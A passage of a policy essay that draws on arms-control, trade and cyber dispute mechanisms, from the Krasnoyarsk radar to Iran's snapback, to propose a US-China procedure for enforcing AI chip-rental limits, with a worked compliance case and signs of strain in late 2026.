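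| Was the new SS-19 missile too large? | US | The two sides had no agreed definition, so they wrote one for the next treaty |
| Why had Moscow not dismantled 41 old launchers on time? | US | Moscow admitted the delay, set a new date and kept new missile submarines from starting sea trials until it had finished |
| Were shelters over American missile silos blocking the view of Soviet satellites? | Soviet Union | Washington made the shelters about half as large |

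The commission also turned some of its answers into rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* reproduces one of them, an understanding on what counts as a test range for missile defences.

The settlement of the dispute over the Soviet Union's late dismantling of missile launchers is the best model for AI. The Soviet Union corrected the breach and gave up something similar in the meantime, so the United States had no need to retaliate.

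### Six years over one radar

The commission could not settle a dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. This one was far inland. The United States raised it in the commission in 1983, and the Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty allowed.

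Podvig and Woolf (2019) report in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that Soviet officials later conceded in the commission that the radar would track space objects poorly. Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987 and largely agreed that it was also unsuitable for guiding a missile defence. Both governments therefore understood the facts fairly well, and more fact-finding would not have ended the dispute.

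Politics kept the dispute going, because President Reagan wanted to build a missile defence that the treaty did not allow, and accusing Moscow of cheating helped him answer his critics. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that Washington played down the commission's role from 1981 to 1985, while public charges of cheating made useful talks harder. Moscow had its own complaint about American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit, and a reply to their paper from UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, says it deserved more attention.

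Before a 1988 review of the treaty, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov suggested disabling all of the radar's functions except space tracking and letting Americans inspect it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He added that Moscow might even destroy the radar. But the American delegation had instructions to seek its dismantling and not to negotiate over it, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*.

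Washington also told Moscow that there would be no new treaty on long-range weapons until Moscow corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the treaty more than he wanted the radar, which he agreed to dismantle in September 1989.

A body for AI could reduce this danger by keeping each complaint private for a fixed period, perhaps 45 days, and hearing any counter-complaint on the same timetable. This would give the technical staff time to work on the dispute before a public quarrel began, though it would not stop a president who wanted one.

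In a later dispute, the two sides did not share the facts. In 2013 the United States told Russia that it had broken the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The treaty's commission did not meet to discuss this until late 2016, and the United States did not name the missile until late 2017. It never gave Russia its evidence that a missile tested from a fixed launcher was the same one Russia had deployed on mobile launchers. The treaty ended in August 2019. If American intelligence discovered a secret Chinese data centre, the United States would have the same reason to hide its evidence, so a neutral secretariat would need its own records.

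Political will can also make a commission too lenient. The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested a version of a single-warhead missile that carried several warheads, and called it a new type. The two governments agreed to tell the missiles apart by a red box on the new one's container. In 2010 the American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller said that no START dispute had become an alleged violation, according to The Moscow Times. That record looks less impressive because Washington could have alleged a violation over the 2007 test and chose not to.

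### The Phase One agreement

The Phase One trade agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020, created a dispute procedure with no neutral party. *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020) reproduces the text. Each government set up an office to receive the other's complaints. An unresolved complaint went from the designated officials to their deputy ministers, then to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier.

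If the two sides still disagreed, the complaining side could suspend an obligation or take another "proportionate" measure. The accused side could not retaliate if it believed the measure was taken in good faith. If it believed the measure was taken in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the whole agreement. No third party judged whether a breach had occurred or whether the response was proportionate. Complaints were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well the procedure worked.

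Under the agreement, China promised to buy $502.4 billion worth of American goods and services in 2020 and 2021, which was $200 billion more than two years of purchases at the 2017 level. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found that it bought $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent of that amount, as The Jakarta Post (2022) reported. This was less than the $302.4 billion it would have bought at the 2017 level, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. Mullen's *US-China trade deal a ‘historic failure’* reports that China did better on farm goods, reaching 83 per cent of the target.

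China was not entirely to blame. Bown's WITA article, *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, calls the target unrealistic and notes that the trade war had already cut American exporters off from Chinese buyers. Project Syndicate's *Bury the US-China Trade Agreement* argues that China could have met the target only by directing purchases, a practice American companies had long complained about. A dispute procedure cannot fix a commitment that a government is unable to meet, or can meet only by breaking market rules.

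### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, examined 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups that the company linked to China. It found that intrusions began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The Cipher Brief reports over 60 active operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement and a handful afterwards. More than half of the fall therefore came before the agreement.

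FireEye credited Xi's reforms of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, which included charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye executive Kevin Mandia also mentioned the sanctions threatened shortly before the agreement, according to Fortune (2016). The agreement probably helped, but it was backed by a credible threat of penalties.

The theft continued despite the fall in attacks. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. In 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement, though the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically", the South China Morning Post reported. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that hackers may have become harder to detect, in which case the counts would exaggerate the improvement.

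It was also hard to say what counted as a breach. FireEye found groups taking navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. Triolo read a 2018 American trade report as in effect finding China in violation, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*. But the State Department cited no specific violation in its statement to Inside Cybersecurity. The agreement had no body that could examine an intrusion and report whether it was commercial theft. A promise to stop the fraudulent copying of AI models would need such a body, as well as agreed forms of evidence, such as the test with unusual answers described earlier.

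### Why trade law offers little

The World Trade Organization (WTO) once settled a dispute over rare earths, which are causing trouble again today. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained about China's limits on rare-earth exports. China lost in 2014 and ended its export quotas at the start of 2015.

A government that loses a WTO case can now block the ruling by appealing it. A panel hears the case first, and the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body. The United States accused that body of exceeding its powers and blocked the appointment of new members. The body has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019 and none since late 2020, so a panel ruling under appeal has no force. China and dozens of other WTO members use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

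WTO challenges to chip controls face a second obstacle, the security exception. The WTO's main agreement on goods lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States says that each government decides for itself when the exception applies. In 2019 a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that judges may check whether an emergency exists. In December 2022 other panels used similar reasoning to rule against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members.

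China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls that same month. Washington replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security, and more than two years later the case was still in consultations. China has its own reason not to push for a ruling, because one that limited the security exception could also limit China's controls on minerals.

American officials had already lost faith in this approach. Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, argued that neither talks nor WTO cases had produced meaningful reform in China, according to *Small Steps Toward the Next Phase of U.S.-China Trade Relations*. The rare-earth case is a partial exception. Trade law might still help with tariffs on ordinary goods, where neither government claims its security is at stake.

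### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which also created the procurement channel, had a more forceful answer to breaches. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but a participant in the deal could trigger their return by reporting a serious breach. Under this procedure, known as "snapback", the sanctions returned automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted.

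Normally Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, sanctions would return unless Iran's supporters passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Iran accepted this partly because it got sanctions relief in return, and it reserved the right to stop keeping its own promises if sanctions returned.

The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Council members refused to recognise the attempt because Washington had left the deal two years earlier. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the procedure. Iran had by then enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. The Europeans offered a delay if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides did not reach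 an agreement. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned eight days later.

The mechanism worked as intended, and no veto could stop it. But Russia and China called it invalid and refused to enforce the sanctions, and Iran declared a recent agreement to resume inspections void. The right to use snapback was also due to expire on 18 October, which pushed the Europeans to act before then.

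The United States and China have no council above them, and each can already withdraw benefits alone. They could still borrow the idea that a benefit ends unless someone renews it. The three-month exchange of rented chips for magnets would work this way. A small benefit that lapses is easier to restore than a whole agreement, so the body should avoid the all-or-nothing penalty in the Iran deal.

### One complaint, step by step

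Suppose the two governments agree to keep the November 2026 limit of 12 million aggregate TPP, or 758 H100s, and China guarantees a supply of magnets in return. A Chinese company rents 700 H100s at one data centre in Johor and 400 at another. Each site is below the limit, but Washington alleges that the company runs them as one system of 1,100 chips.

| Step | Deadline | What happens | How Washington could stall | How Beijing could stall |
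|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Day 0 | Washington privately names the sites, dates and rule; the company must keep its records and rent no more chips | Hide details to protect its sources | Say the notice is too vague to answer |
| Data request | Day 10 | The secretariat collects network logs, contracts and electricity records | Stop an American supplier from handing over records | Tell the company that Chinese data law forbids it to cooperate |
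| Expert finding | Day 30 | Three engineers report whether the sites were linked, and for how long | Reject the neutral engineer | Reject the neutral engineer or keep asking for more time |
| Response | Day 45 | The political leaders agree on a remedy, or Washington applies a limited one | Demand a penalty that China cannot accept | Refuse to schedule the meeting |
| Restoration | Day 105 | The normal limit returns after a check | Claim that doubts remain | Delay the inspectors' visit |

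The engineers could look for the traffic that joint training produces. If the two sites were training a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each full exchange of updates would be about 140 gigabytes. This would take about 11 seconds on a 100-gigabit-per-second line, so the logs would show heavy traffic at regular intervals. Compression could make the bursts smaller, and ordinary backups also move large files, so the engineers would compare the traffic with the company's job records.

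Suppose they find that the sites were linked for 60 days and that the company used 342 chips too many throughout, a total of 20,520 chip-days. Washington could cut the company's allowance from 758 chips to 416 for the next 60 days, which would take back the same amount of computing power. On day 105 the allowance would return to 758 if inspectors had confirmed that the sites were separated.

China could not stop magnet shipments over a response of this size. If it thought Washington had miscalculated, it could ask the secretariat to check the figures within ten days. Under Phase One, China could only accept such a measure or leave the whole agreement.

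A few rules would make stalling less useful. The timetable would continue even if a government missed a deadline. If one side withheld its records, the experts could draw their conclusions from the remaining ones, and Malaysia could supply the electricity data. Both governments would approve a list of neutral engineers in advance, and the secretariat would choose one by lot. The response would end on day 105 unless the engineers found a continuing breach, so Washington could not prolong it by claiming doubts.

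If the engineers found no link, Washington would have to close the complaint and let the company rent again. If they could not tell, the company could keep its chips but would have to install a traffic monitor between the sites. Restraint depends on how long detection takes, and the 45 days before a response add to that time, so the freeze on new rentals should begin with the notice.

China would need the same procedure for its own complaints. If Washington left a tenth of licence applications unanswered after the agreed deadline, China might hold back a tenth of the guaranteed magnets until Washington answered them.

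These rules would make it clear within about six weeks whether a dispute came from a misunderstanding, a company's cheating or a government's decision to stop cooperating, but they could not force either government to stay.

### Signs of failure in autumn 2026

A mediating body usually shows signs of trouble before it collapses. One sign is that a government cancels meetings over an unrelated dispute, as China did with military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The new bodies did not show this sign in November. Trump and Xi met three days after the American chip rule appeared. Ng reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also just resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. Farm officials still met in Beijing the following week.

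New controls that arrive without notice are a worse sign, and two came within ten days. China's Commerce Ministry said that the chip rule of 16 November violated understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). On 25 November, the day after the farm talks ended, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including 20 per cent for China. Washington may have warned Beijing privately, but there is no public evidence that it used the new bodies to do so.

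A third sign is official statements without data. China's Commerce Ministry called the September trade consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the ministry used the same words for the Board of Trade's meeting on 13 November and for the farm talks. None of these accounts gives a figure for purchases, tariff cuts or licences that would let an outsider check progress. Early meetings often produce little, so the lack of figures would be more worrying if it continued through 2027.

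Governments that lose confidence also make shorter commitments. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States for a year, but on 24 November it extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says the new end date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce. The shorter period may therefore reflect timing rather than lost confidence, but it gives American manufacturers little security.

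The extension still showed restraint, since Beijing had threatened countermeasures a week earlier. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) attributes this partly to Xi's wish for stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and says Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the chip rule. The restraint depends on Xi's calculations, and the new bodies have done little to secure it. On 26 November China asked Washington to return to settling disputes through "dialogue and consultations" and reserved the right to retaliate over the planned tariff. The Board of Trade is the obvious place for that complaint, but its procedures don't designate anyone to rule on it.
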